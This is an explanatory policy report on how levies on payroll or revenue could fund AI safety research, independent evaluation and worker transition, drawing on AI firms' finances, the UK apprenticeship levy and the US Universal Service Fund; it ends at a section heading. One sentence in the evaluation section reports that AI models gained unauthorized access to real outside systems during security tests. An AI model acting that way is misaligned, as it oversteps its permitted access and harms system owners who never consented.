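# How to fund AI safety and worker transition when AI firms employ few people

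## What a levy is, and why the number of employees matters

A levy is a compulsory charge that a government collects for a stated purpose. Governments charge employers to fund apprenticeships, telephone companies to fund rural lines, and banks to fund the agencies that supervise them. Many levies are charged on wages, partly because employers already report wages to the tax authorities and partly because big businesses have usually been big employers. The second reason applies less to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They have very large sales and few staff, so a levy on wages collects little from them relative to their size. This matters to anyone who wants the AI industry to help pay for safety research, independent testing of AI models, or support for workers whose jobs AI takes over.

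### Large sales, small staffs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Nolan's account of the company's share-sale prospectus (*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). Its revenue over the previous twelve months was more than $6.6 million per employee, up from $1.4 million a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026). The retailer Walmart reported revenue of about $681 billion and about 2.1 million employees for the year to January 2025, which is roughly $324,000 per employee, a twentieth of Anthropic's figure.

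The gap is wider when measured by market value. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading in November 2026 (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). That is about $245 million per employee.

Revenue figures for AI firms need some care because they can be either booked or annualized. Booked revenue is what a firm sold in a past period. Annualized or "run-rate" revenue scales recent sales up to a full year, so in a fast-growing firm it far exceeds booked revenue. Anthropic booked $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its run-rate was about $81 billion by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That was more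 than double the roughly $35 billion it had booked over the twelve months to September.

The numbers for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are less firm. Its quarterly revenue first reached $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months before. The two may count different things, and the lower figure is closer to the $40 billion a year implied by the quarterly revenue. Headcount is also uncertain. OpenAI had 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double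 Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report. The table therefore gives a range for OpenAI.

| Firm | Revenue | Kind of figure | Employees | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $35bn | Booked, 12 months to 30 September 2026 | 5,300 (30 September 2026) | $6.6m |
| Anthropic | about $81bn | Annualized, 31 October 2026 | 5,300 (30 September 2026) | $15.3m |
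| OpenAI | $40bn | Booked third quarter of 2026, times four | 4,500 (March 2026) to 8,000 (plan for end of 2026) | $5.0m to $8.9m |
| OpenAI | about $50bn | Annualized, end of November 2026 | 4,500 to 8,000, as above | $6.3m to $11.1m |
| Walmart | about $681bn | Booked, year to January 2025 | about 2.1 million | $0.32m |

Both AI developers are small-headcount firms, meaning they employ very few people relative to their sales or market value, whichever row is used.

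AI firms can have large wage bills even with few employees. OpenAI's British subsidiary had 110 staff on average in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, about £2.3 million each, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, or 19% of its revenue, against $8.95 billion on compute (the processing done by chips to train and run AI models) and related infrastructure. A levy on pay would therefore raise some money from both firms, and much more than a flat charge per worker would.

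The larger difficulty for a wage levy is that Anthropic's personnel costs are growing more slowly than its revenue. EconoTimes, citing the prospectus, reports that personnel costs rose 486% in a year while revenue rose 1,300%. These rates imply that personnel costs were about 46% of revenue in the first half of 2025, and that the share of revenue a wage levy can reach more than halved over the next twelve months. Stock-based pay accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase in personnel costs and cash pay for $510 million, so a levy that excludes share awards from its legal definition of wages would miss most of the growth.

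### Why firms acting alone buy too little

The case for charging AI firms starts with public goods, which benefit people who did not pay for them. Suppose a piece of safety research costs $100 million and would save each of ten AI firms $30 million. Together the firms would save $300 million, but a firm that paid for the research alone would lose $70 million. Each firm therefore does best by letting another one pay, which economists call free riding. A compulsory charge of $10 million on each firm would fund the research and leave each of them $20 million better off.

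Something like this free-riding appears in Anthropic's plans. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the company will host outside evaluators whatever other firms do, but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. The example also shows the limit of the free-riding argument. Firms do pay for some safety work, since customers will not buy a model that ignores instructions, but they underfund the work that mainly benefits rivals and bystanders.

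Three things in particular need funding, and they differ greatly in cost.

*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems do what people intend. It benefits every developer that can copy a published method and everyone a misaligned model might harm. Anthropic's personnel costs are roughly $1.2 million per employee a year. At that rate, a thousand researchers would cost more than $1 billion a year, excluding compute.

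*Evaluation capacity* means the staff, computing power and access needed to test AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior independently of their makers. Customers, governments and third parties all benefit from it. For example, Nolan reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. The owners of those systems had no say in how carefully the company tested. One national evaluator costs between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

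*Worker transition* covers income support, retraining and job placement for people whose work AI displaces. It benefits those people first, then the employers who hire them and the places where they live. Supporting one million workers at $20,000 each would cost $20 billion, many times the other two costs combined.

Worker transition is only partly a public good, because a retrained worker keeps most of the gain as higher pay. Companies can still free ride by hiring workers whose retraining a competitor paid for in full. But much of the argument for public money rests on fairness and insurance, because displaced workers bear a loss they did not cause and could not easily have insured against.

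### Base, rate and yield

Every levy has a base, which is the quantity that the law charges: wages, sales, compute or profit, for example. The rate is the percentage of the base that the payer owes, or a fixed sum per unit. The yield is the money that the levy raises:

yield = rate × base

A levy of 1% on the £258 million that OpenAI's British subsidiary spent on staff would yield £2.58 million.

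The base in this formula can change in response to the rate. If a 2% levy on sales of $100 billion leads firms to move a tenth of those sales to where the levy doesn't apply, it raises $1.8 billion instead of $2 billion. A forecast that multiplies a new rate by last year's base will therefore usually be too high, unless the base is growing quickly.

Incidence is the question of who ends up poorer because of a levy, whoever hands over the money. An AI developer that owes a levy can raise its prices, hold down its staff's pay, squeeze its suppliers or accept a lower profit. In a competitive market, for a small levy on sales, the textbook result is

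buyers' share of the burden = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

where an elasticity is the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1% change in price, with the minus sign on demand left out. If supply responds three times as strongly as demand, buyers bear three quarters of the levy. The side that can least easily walk away pays most.

A handful of firms dominate the market for advanced AI models, so the formula is only a rough guide there. But these firms compete strongly on price. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan. A developer would therefore struggle to pass a levy on to customers if its competitors didn't have to pay it. If they all owed the same levy, they could all raise prices, and customers would bear more of the cost.

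Earmarking means reserving the proceeds of a levy for one purpose by law. It spares an evaluator or a research fund from competing for money in the general budget each year, and it can make the levy more acceptable to those who pay it. But it ties spending to the amount the levy raises, when spending should depend on need. If the law had reserved a fixed percentage of Anthropic's sales for testing its models, the testers' budget would have grown fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, regardless of how much testing was needed. Earmarking also does not guarantee extra money, because a legislature can cut an agency's ordinary grant by the amount the levy raises.

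### Two problems with charging wages

People often confuse two objections to paying for AI safety and worker transition out of wages. One is about who pays, and the other is about how much in wages there is to charge.

In an economy with total income of $1,000 billion, of which workers receive $600 billion, a 1% levy on wages yields $6 billion. Suppose AI firms come to earn $100 billion of the total while paying only $20 billion in wages, and wages elsewhere rise enough to keep the wage total at $600 billion. The levy still yields $6 billion, but mostly from the wrong firms. The AI firms earn 10% of the income but pay about 3% of the levy, and employers in retail, health care and construction pay nearly all the rest.

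In the other case, the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, falls from 60% to 50%. The same levy then yields $5 billion, even if every AI firm pays all it owes. To get back to $6 billion, the government would have to raise the rate to 1.2%, which would make workers more expensive relative to machines when the labor share is already falling. Growth can offset the lost revenue. If total income rose to $1,500 billion with the labor share at 50%, the levy would yield $7.5 billion, though that would still be a smaller share of income than before.

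Economists disagree about whether and how fast the labor share will fall, but a large fall would reach well beyond levies. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*: payroll taxes supply about 36% of the total and individual income taxes about 49%, only a fifth of which is attributable to business and investment income. They warn that payroll taxes would shrink relative to the economy just as spending on retraining and income support had to rise. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council; the company had no input into the analysis.)

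A narrow levy on AI developers can deal with the first problem, because it only has to reach firms that a wage levy misses, but it can't deal with the second, because it would raise too little. The US government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so labor supplied something like $3.9 trillion. The latest annualized revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI add up to about $131 billion. All of that revenue would replace little more than 3% of what labor pays. A 1% levy on it would yield $1.3 billion, which is a large sum for alignment research and evaluation, or enough to support about 65,000 displaced workers at $20,000 each.

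Korinek and Lockwood's answer to the second problem is a broad shift from taxing labor to taxing consumption. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) also consider a later stage in which autonomous AI systems produce most economic value and absorb a growing share of resources, so that human consumption too becomes an inadequate tax base. That stage is hypothetical, but it is a reason not to assume that any one base will remain adequate indefinitely.

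### Five tests for a levy base

One test of a levy's base is whether it grows with the value that AI creates. Anthropic's revenue does better on this test than its payroll. Revenue is an imperfect measure, though, because price cuts can hold sales down while customers use the models more. Profit may lag further behind the value created. Korinek and Lockwood describe a possible future in which AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest most of the surplus, leaving little taxable profit.

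A base also has to be something that an official can measure, which can be hard with profit. In one prospectus, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million, an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion and a positive operating cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first six months of 2026. The net loss is so large mainly because of a $72.4 billion accounting charge on convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. A law that puts a levy on profit has to define which of these figures it means. Revenue is simpler, but nearly half of Anthropic's passes through cloud marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run, so the law would have to settle which company made the sale.

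Firms can also avoid a levy. They can shrink their payroll by paying people in shares or hiring contractors, book sales through a foreign subsidiary, or move computing work abroad. Some of these moves cost much more than others, and a base is safer where escaping the levy costs more than paying it. Korinek and Lockwood count ease of evasion among the practical reasons to tax some goods more heavily than others, and suggest that easily monitored digital services could bear higher rates.

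Who bears the levy matters most when its purpose is to help people who have lost out. If AI developers pass it on by raising the prices of their tools, it falls partly on small businesses and on the workers the fund should support. That may be tolerable for a levy of a fraction of a percent that pays for safety testing, but it is harder to defend for one large enough to finance worker transition.

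The last test is stability. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, so a quarterly levy on operating profit would have raised nothing three months after a good result. OpenAI's revenue has been steadier, but EconoTimes reported that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's own projections. There is a trade-off between stability and growth, and how much of each a fund needs depends on what it pays for. An evaluator must pay salaries every month, so it needs steady income and can do without a windfall. A transition fund needs the most money when layoffs peak, which may well be when sales and profits are falling.

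## Charging payroll: what apprenticeship levies show

Apprenticeship levies are the best-documented way of taxing payroll for a stated purpose. Employers pay a small percentage of their wage bills to fund training. The United Kingdom has had a national levy since April 2017. It has raised steady and growing sums, but part of the money is not spent on training.

### How the UK levy works

An employer takes 0.5% of its annual pay bill, subtracts an allowance of £15,000, and pays the rest to the tax authority each month along with its other payroll taxes. In effect, it owes nothing on the first £3 million of its pay bill and 0.5% of everything above that. The pay bill means earnings on which the employer owes National Insurance, the UK's main payroll tax, so it includes salaries, bonuses and shares that staff can readily sell. Connected companies must share one allowance, so a group can't escape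 the levy by splitting itself up.

Only about 2% of employers pay the levy, but at least 60% of employees work for one of them, according to a 2017 analysis by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research institute in London.

In England, each employer that pays the levy can open an online account, where it receives a credit for the levy on its English staff. It spends the credit on approved training for apprentices, who may be new recruits or existing employees. *The Growth and Skills Levy*, guidance from the Department for Education, explains that the credit is only notional. The government pays the training provider from a separate budget and reduces the employer's balance by the same amount. Unused credit expires. The same budget covers most or all of the training costs at smaller employers that pay no levy.

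The government has now turned the apprenticeship levy into a broader Growth and Skills Levy. The rate and the £3 million threshold stayed the same, but the rules for getting money back became tighter in August 2026, following decisions that the Department for Education's *Budget 2025* summarizes:

- The government stopped adding 10% to the credit in employers' accounts.
- New credit expires after 12 months instead of 24.
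- An employer that has used up its credit pays 25% of the cost of further training for apprentices aged 25 and over, up from 5%. On a £3,500 course, that is £875 instead of £175. Training for younger apprentices is free to the employer.

The government also allowed employers to spend the credit on "apprenticeship units", courses of 30 to 140 hours for existing staff, including three on managing the adoption of AI. At the same time, it withdrew funding from 16 full apprenticeships, including three popular management courses that mostly served staff aged 25 and over. In October 2026, ministers were drawing up plans to make employers pay a quarter of the training costs of older apprentices, according to *Employers face paying more for training older apprentices* (Camden, 2026).

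### The charge on two firms with equal sales

Suppose an AI firm and a retailer each have UK sales of £2 billion a year. The AI firm pays its 100 employees an average of £500,000, so its pay bill is £50 million. The retailer pays its 20,000 employees, many of them part-time, an average of £20,000, so its pay bill is £400 million.

AI firm: 0.5% × £50 million − £15,000 = £235,000

Retailer: 0.5% × £400 million − £15,000 = £1,985,000

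The retailer pays more than eight times as much on the same sales. Its levy comes to about 0.1% of sales, and the AI firm's to about 0.01%. The AI firm's payroll levy rate would have to be 4% for it to pay as much as the retailer.

Very high pay narrows the gap. If the AI firm paid its staff £2.3 million each, the average cost of an employee at OpenAI's British subsidiary in 2025, it would owe £1,135,000, or 57% of the retailer's bill. But if the AI firm then doubled its sales without hiring anyone or raising pay, its levy would not change, and the gap would widen again.

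Some very profitable firms would pay no levy. *Apprenticeship levy*, a briefing that calls for abolishing the charge, points out that it falls on employers of low-paid staff with payrolls over £3 million, but not on employers of highly paid staff with smaller payrolls. A start-up with ten engineers on £290,000 each has a pay bill of £2.9 million, so it owes nothing, whatever its sales.

Both firms' net contributions would also be smaller than these sums, because both can claim training in return. *Flex and match* (Evans, 2024), a report for the Learning and Work Institute, says that English levy payers spent about half of their credit on average. At that rate, the AI firm's net contribution would be less than £120,000.

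### Steady receipts, and a budget that did not follow them

The levy's revenue has been fairly predictable. In 2015 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official forecaster, expected the levy to raise £11.6 billion in its first four years. After ten months of receipts, it cut that forecast by 8% to £10.7 billion, mainly because it had lowered its forecasts for earnings, according to Camden's *Levy revenue forecasts downgraded by the best part of a billion*. Later forecasts were too low. In November 2023 the OBR raised its forecasts for each of two years by £300 million because pay was rising faster than expected, according to Camden's *OBR forecast hikes apprenticeship levy intake to £4bn next year*. Higher pay also means more employers have to pay the levy, because the £3 million threshold has not changed since 2017.

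The table compares that 2023 forecast with what the levy raised and with England's training budget. The receipts and budgets come from a minister's answer of 19 November 2026 in UK Parliament's *Apprentices* (2026).

| Financial year | OBR forecast, November 2023 | UK levy receipts | England's apprenticeship budget | Budget as a share of receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | £3.9bn | £3,841m | £2,585m | 67% |
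| 2024–25 | £4.0bn | £4,100m | £2,769m | 68% |
| 2025–26 | £4.1bn | £4,391m | £3,114m | 71% |

The largest miss, in 2025–26, was only about 7%. Levy receipts are far steadier than Anthropic's operating profit, so payroll would be a much safer base for funding an agency with regular salaries to pay.

The gap between receipts and budget has two causes. First, employers across the UK pay the levy, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland receive about £500 million a year to spend as they choose. Second, the Treasury keeps the rest of the gap. This "top-slice" will be about £700 million in 2026–27, according to *DWP swerved apprenticeship overspend with mid-year cash boost* (Camden, 2026). It will rise to £1.14 billion in 2028–29 if receipts keep growing and spending falls as planned, though both figures rely on OBR forecasts from before its October 2026 outlook.

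The levy is not strictly earmarked, because the Treasury sets the training budget separately. The IFS economist Imran Tahir told Camden in 2023 that the name "apprenticeship levy" was slightly misleading. The IFS had warned in 2017 that most of the new revenue would go elsewhere. It expected the levy to raise £2.8 billion in 2019–20, while planned apprenticeship funding in England was to rise by only £640 million over three years. *Milburn sets out apprenticeship shake-up to favour young people* (Camden, 2026) reports that a government-commissioned review of youth unemployment by the former minister Alan Milburn has urged the Treasury to stop withholding levy money. It was unclear in mid-November 2026 whether the government would agree.

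Separating spending from levy receipts can protect a programme when receipts fall. The Department for Education promises in its guidance that investment will stay the same even then, and when the apprenticeship budget was overspent for the first time in 2024–25, the government added £345 million. The same protection could help a fund for AI evaluation in a bad year for the industry. But the companies that pay would want to know what happens to the surplus in a good year, and a law that left this to the finance ministry would probably lead to the same result as in Britain.

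### Fewer starts, older apprentices

The levy was meant to accompany an expansion of apprenticeships. Ministers had promised three million starts by 2020 but fell a million short. Evans found in 2024 that annual starts had dropped 31% since the 2017 reforms, and 37% among people under 19.

The mix of apprenticeships changed even more than the total. Starts at level 2, the standard of the exams English pupils take at 16, fell by 74%, and starts at level 3, equivalent to the exams at 18, fell by 22%. Starts at level 4 and above, which is higher education, more than quadrupled. Annual spending on these higher apprenticeships rose from £167 million to £888 million in five years. By 2022–23, 55% of apprentices at levy-paying employers were 25 or older and 15% were under 19, compared with 40% under 19 at other employers.

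The fall among young people has not reversed. Skills England (2026), a government agency, reports that the number of young people starting apprenticeships fell by 40% over ten years.

The levy could have caused some of this, because an employer with expiring credit and no need for school leavers can spend it on degrees for its own managers. The reforms also removed much of the difference in government funding between older and younger apprentices. Before 2017, the government paid about half as much for an apprentice over 25 as for a teenager.

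But the levy arrived alongside other changes that made apprenticeships more demanding, including a 12-month minimum length and a rule that a fifth of working time must go to training away from the job. To separate these effects, *The impact of the Apprenticeship Levy on Apprenticeships and other training outcomes* (Patrignani, Conlon and colleagues, 2021) compared employers that paid the levy with similar employers that did not. Low-level starts fell in both groups but fell less among levy payers, whose higher-level starts also rose more. The study found no substantial difference between the groups in other kinds of training.

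They read this as strongly suggesting that the levy increased starts on balance between 2015–16 and 2018–19, especially at higher levels. On that reading, the total fell because of the other reforms, and would have fallen further without the levy. They are cautious about the result because the levy has no sharp cut-off that would make firms on either side of the threshold a clean comparison. The comparison may also overstate the levy's effect, because the 2017 reforms made smaller employers contribute to training costs, which may have put off some employers in the comparison group. *Edge publishes report to examine the impact of apprenticeship reforms*, from the Edge Foundation, an education charity, describes these contributions as a problem for some smaller employers. The foundation also found that the move toward older apprentices and existing staff had begun before the levy.

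Smaller employers' share of the budget has also fallen. The system was designed on the assumption that levy payers would leave about half of their credit unspent, which leaves money for other employers. As levy payers use more of their credit, less is left. They received 62% of spending on the two groups in 2018–19. By 2025–26 their share was 72%, or £2,200 million against £859 million for employers that pay no levy, according to a second ministerial answer, in UK Parliament's *Apprentices* (2026).

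### Training that would have happened anyway

A subsidy is wasted to the extent that it pays for something the recipient would have bought anyway, which economists call deadweight. If half of the subsidized training would have happened without the subsidy, £100 of public money buys £50 of extra training and saves employers £50.

The levy carries a high risk of deadweight because it covers nearly the whole cost of training. Tahir's *Behind the numbers* reports that levy payers used to get back up to 110% of what they had paid in and other employers had 95% of their costs met, whereas earlier schemes typically paid half the cost for adults. The IFS recommends a lower subsidy at a single rate for large and small employers. The 2026 changes go partway by removing the 10% top-up and charging levy payers a quarter of the cost once they run out of credit, but those with credit left still pay nothing.

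Nobody has a good estimate of deadweight under the levy. The closest evidence is from Train to Gain, an English scheme of the late 2000s that subsidized workplace training. Stein's *IFS calls for uniform subsidy rate for apprenticeship levy* reports that the National Audit Office found half the employers in the scheme would have paid for the training themselves. The IFS warned in 2023 that letting employers spend the levy on training other than apprenticeships could repeat Train to Gain's mistake. Apprenticeship units are a step in that direction because they fund short courses for people already in work, a kind of training many employers would buy anyway.

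There is no sign that the levy reversed the decline in overall training by employers. Evans reports that employers' investment in training fell by £3.5 billion, or 7%, over the period of the reforms.

Similarly, an AI safety levy that credited developers for spending on their own safety teams would pay for a lot of work they already do. Only the money developers left unclaimed would go to research that no single developer has a reason to fund.

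### Who bears the cost

In 2015 the OBR called the levy "economically equivalent to a payroll tax" and said it expected employers to pass most of the cost to employees through lower wages. It later estimated that the levy would reduce total wages by 0.3% by 2020–21. UK wages were roughly £900 billion a year at the time, so the reduction would be about £2.7 billion, nearly all of what the levy was due to raise. The OBR's estimate rests on an assumption about how payroll taxes usually work, not on a measurement of pay after 2017.

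Employers cannot cut wages immediately, so they bear more of the cost at first. When the UK raised employers' National Insurance in 2025, the OBR assumed that firms would pass on 60% of the cost in the first year, through lower wages and higher prices, and take the other 40% out of profits. It expected 76% to come out of real wages in the second year, The Independent reported.

These averages may not fit either example firm. Many of the retailer's staff earn close to the minimum wage, so it can't cut their pay and is more likely to raise prices or hire fewer people. The AI firm's engineers can move to a competitor or another country, so the firm would find it hard to lower their pay and would probably absorb the cost. The owners of AI companies might therefore bear a larger share of their firms' levy than the owners of an average business would. But AI companies would pay so little of the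 total that most of the burden would still fall on workers in other industries.

### Repairs tried elsewhere

Other levies have changed the payroll base to deal with some of its weaknesses. Three of them are useful here.

**The UK construction levy.** Building firms rely heavily on self-employed subcontractors, who are not on the payroll. The Construction Industry Training Board therefore charges 0.35% of employees' pay and 1.25% of payments to subcontractors from whom the firm must withhold income tax, at rates the government set in 2022. A builder that spends £10 million on each owes £35,000 for its employees and £125,000 for its subcontractors, so moving people off the payroll would not reduce its levy. The levy exempts small firms and raises roughly £200 million a year.

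The levy on payments to subcontractors works because builders already report those payments to the tax authority. However, it does not apply to subcontractors whose good tax record allows them to be paid without tax withheld. An AI version could cover outsourced data labeling and contract engineers, but it would not cover compute, the main thing AI firms buy instead of labor.

**Denmark's contribution per employee.** Danish employers pay a fixed sum for each full-time worker into a fund called AUB, which reimburses employers for apprentices' wages while they are at school. The sum changes from year to year and has recently been around £300 per worker. It is very easy to calculate and requires no definition of pay. For AI it is the worst of the three designs, because an employer pays the same levy for an engineer earning £500,000 as for a full-time cashier. Singapore's skills levy has a similar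 effect because it charges 0.25% of only the first S$4,500 of monthly pay, so an employer pays at most S$11.25 a month per employee.

**Seattle's tax on high salaries.** Since 2021, Seattle has taxed large employers on the pay of highly paid staff in the city. The tax originally applied to businesses with a Seattle payroll of at least $7 million, and only to the pay of employees earning $150,000 or more. Rates ran from 0.7% to 2.4%, with the highest rate for employees earning $400,000 or more at businesses with the largest payrolls. The city has since raised the thresholds with inflation and adjusted the rates slightly.

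The table applies these designs to the AI firm and the retailer. The Seattle figures use the original rates and assume that all staff work in the city and that 100 of the retailer's managers earn £150,000 each.

| Design | AI firm: 100 staff, £50m pay | Retailer: 20,000 staff, £400m pay |
|---|---|---|
| UK apprenticeship levy | £235,000 | £1,985,000 |
| £300 per employee, as in Denmark | £30,000 | £6,000,000 (less for part-time staff) |
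| Tax on high salaries, as in Seattle | £850,000 | £105,000 |

Seattle's design is the only one that makes the AI firm pay more than the retailer. It also spares low-paid workers, who would otherwise lose some of their wages to the levy.

The tax has drawbacks, though. It raised about $250 million in its first year and about $360 million in 2024, nearly $50 million less than the city had forecast for 2024. A few technology companies pay most of it, and much of their employees' pay is in shares, so revenue rises and falls with the stock market. Companies can also avoid the tax by moving staff a few miles outside the city. The council passed it mainly to pay for affordable housing but later used much of the money to fill gaps in the general budget. The UK Treasury has done something similar with the apprenticeship levy.

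Even Seattle's rates take only about 0.04% of the AI firm's sales. To raise 1% of sales, or £20 million, a levy would have to take 40% of the firm's wage bill. High rates on a small payroll would push the firm to employ its engineers elsewhere long before they raised that much.

### If labor's share falls

Everything so far concerns who pays. The other problem with payroll is that AI might shrink the labor share.

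Korinek and Lockwood derive a ceiling on what taxes on labor can raise. Write *s* for the labor share and ε for the elasticity of labor supply, which is the percentage by which people work more when their take-home wage rises by 1%. Then:

revenue-maximizing tax rate = 1 ÷ (1 + ε*s*)

maximum revenue as a share of output = *s* ÷ (1 + ε*s*)

A higher rate takes more from each dollar of wages, but people work less in response. Output and total wages then fall, though by less than hours do, because hourly wages rise as labor becomes scarcer. The first formula gives the rate at which these effects balance. The second multiplies that rate by the labor share.

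If ε is 0.5, a middling value among published estimates, and the labor share is 60%, the revenue-maximizing rate is 77%. Labor taxes can then raise at most 0.6 ÷ 1.3, or about 46% of output. If the labor share falls to 30%, the rate rises to 87%, but the maximum revenue falls to 0.3 ÷ 1.15, or about 26% of output. The higher rate makes up some of the loss, but not most of it. The maximum revenue approaches zero as the labor share does.

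The result depends on a simple model with a single flat tax rate, a standard production function in which wages are a fixed share of output, and a stock of capital that does not respond to the tax. It also describes a ceiling that no apprenticeship levy comes near. A 0.5% levy yields 0.5% of the labor share, so if that share falls from 60% of output to 30%, the yield falls from 0.30% of output to 0.15%. The yield in dollars could still rise. Korinek and Lockwood note that AI powerful enough to cut the labor share this much would probably also increase output greatly, so total earnings might go up or down. In this example, output would have to double for the levy to raise as much as before.

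The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies, thinks the concern is overstated. Its paper *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* models how far the US labor share would have to fall before total tax revenue dropped below its starting level. The model begins with the 2023 labor share of 57% and revenue of about $4.7 trillion. The economy then grows at its average rate for 2004 to 2024, which raises revenue to about $4.9 trillion in the first year if the labor share stays at 57%.

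To cancel out that growth, the labor share would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in a single year. To keep revenue from rising after that, the share would have to keep falling, to about 47% in the second year and about 21% by the tenth. ITIF considers this close to implausible. The labor share has declined by an average of about 0.1 percentage points a year over 73 years, and it mostly stayed between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023, even as computers and the internet arrived. ITIF expects that workers who lose jobs to AI will move into new occupations, as earlier generations did.

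The historical record is the strongest part of this argument. If the decline continued at its old pace, ordinary growth would make up for the loss many times over. But the figures only show how large a fall the budget could absorb, and can't rule out that fall. Whether it happens depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs at similar pay, and ITIF assumes they will because they have in the past. Korinek and Lockwood consider machines that can do essentially all valuable work, which would be without precedent. They accept, though, that people may still pay for some things made or done by humans.

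ITIF's test is also lenient because it only counts a fall in dollar revenue, even though the cost of pensions, health care and public salaries rises with prices and wages. The model's economy grows a little over 4% a year before adjusting for inflation, so it would be about 50% larger after ten years. Revenue that stayed flat in dollars would by then have fallen by about a third as a share of output. The model also leaves out any extra spending on people who have lost their jobs.

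Another weakness of ITIF's model is that labor supplies only 57% of revenue, because the model taxes labor income at 17% and total revenue is also about 17% of output. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that labor supplies about three quarters. With their figure, the falls in the labor share needed to reduce revenue would be about a quarter smaller, and the threshold in the tenth year would be a labor share of roughly 30% instead of 21%.

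ITIF's model leaves out some tax revenue, which weakens ITIF's own case. When income moves from workers to the owners of capital, the model includes the lost labor tax but not the tax on the extra profits and dividends, which would recover some of the money. The model also keeps growth at its historical rate, though AI that displaced workers quickly might well make the economy grow faster.

A payroll levy draws only on wages, so total tax revenue, which also includes taxes on profits and sales, is a poor guide to how much the levy would raise. With the same growth rate, a fixed-rate levy would raise fewer dollars than at the start if the labor share dropped below about 55% in the first year, or below about 37% by the tenth. Those would be large drops by historical standards, but the levy's revenue would start to fall well before total government revenue did.

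ITIF agrees with Korinek and Lockwood more on policy than on what to expect from AI. ITIF opposes changing the tax system mainly because it expects heavier taxes on capital to discourage investment in AI and in research. Korinek and Lockwood also advise against taxing the ordinary return on capital while people remain the main consumers. They prefer consumption taxes, which could include charges on AI tokens sold to final users, and would leave taxes on compute for a much later stage.

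## Charging a narrow kind of revenue: what the Universal Service Fund shows

A levy on sales would reach firms with few employees, which a payroll levy largely misses. The United States has had one since the late 1990s. Telephone companies pay a percentage of some of their revenue into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet service for people and places that the market serves badly. The fund spends about as much as it did ten years ago, but the percentage has more than doubled because the kind of revenue it applies to is disappearing. The same could happen to a levy on AI sales if the kind of revenue it covers shrinks.

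### What the fund pays for and who pays

When AT&T was a regulated monopoly, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) arranged for profitable phone routes to subsidize costly ones. Congress ended the monopoly system in 1996 and replaced the hidden subsidies with an explicit fund. The table gives the amount each of the fund's four current programs needed for July to September 2026, according to the FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026).

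| Program | What it pays for | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|
| High Cost | Phone and internet networks in rural and other expensive areas | $1,079m |
| Schools and Libraries ("E-Rate") | Discounted internet service | $551m |
| Lifeline | A discount, usually $9.25 a month, for low-income households | $190m |
| Rural Health Care | Discounted service for rural clinics and hospitals | $183m |
| Total | | $2,003m |

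The Communications Act requires every carrier of interstate telecommunications to contribute to the Universal Service Fund "on an equitable and nondiscriminatory basis", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In practice, the contributors are landline and mobile phone companies and, since 2006, companies that carry phone calls over the internet. They owe the levy on what customers pay them for interstate and international calls, but not on broadband subscriptions.

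The FCC created a nonprofit corporation, the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), to run the fund day to day. USAC forecasts each program's costs, bills the carriers and pays out the subsidies.

### How the FCC sets the rate

Most levies have a fixed rate, so their yield rises and falls with the base. The Universal Service Fund works the other way round. Every quarter, the FCC works out how much money the programs need and sets whatever rate will raise it. This rate is the contribution factor:

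contribution factor = money needed ÷ assessable revenue

For the third quarter of 2026, USAC projected $7.222 billion in interstate and international revenue. The FCC subtracted the $2.003 billion the fund needed, because carriers add the levy to customers' bills and report the proceeds as revenue, so they would otherwise owe a levy on the levy. It also took off 1% for contributions it expected to go unpaid.

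base = ($7.222 billion − $2.003 billion) × 0.99 = $5.167 billion

contribution factor = $2.003 billion ÷ $5.167 billion = 38.8%

Each carrier's invoice includes a similar discount. A carrier that reports revenue of $100 million, including the surcharge, pays about $28 million. Its customers paid the other $72 million for the service itself, so the surcharge adds about 39% to the price of the service.

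This method gives the programs the money they need even when the industry's sales fall. It also avoids a surplus like the one the UK Treasury keeps from the apprenticeship levy. The drawback is that a falling base pushes up the rate without anyone deciding that carriers should pay more.

### A rising rate on a shrinking base

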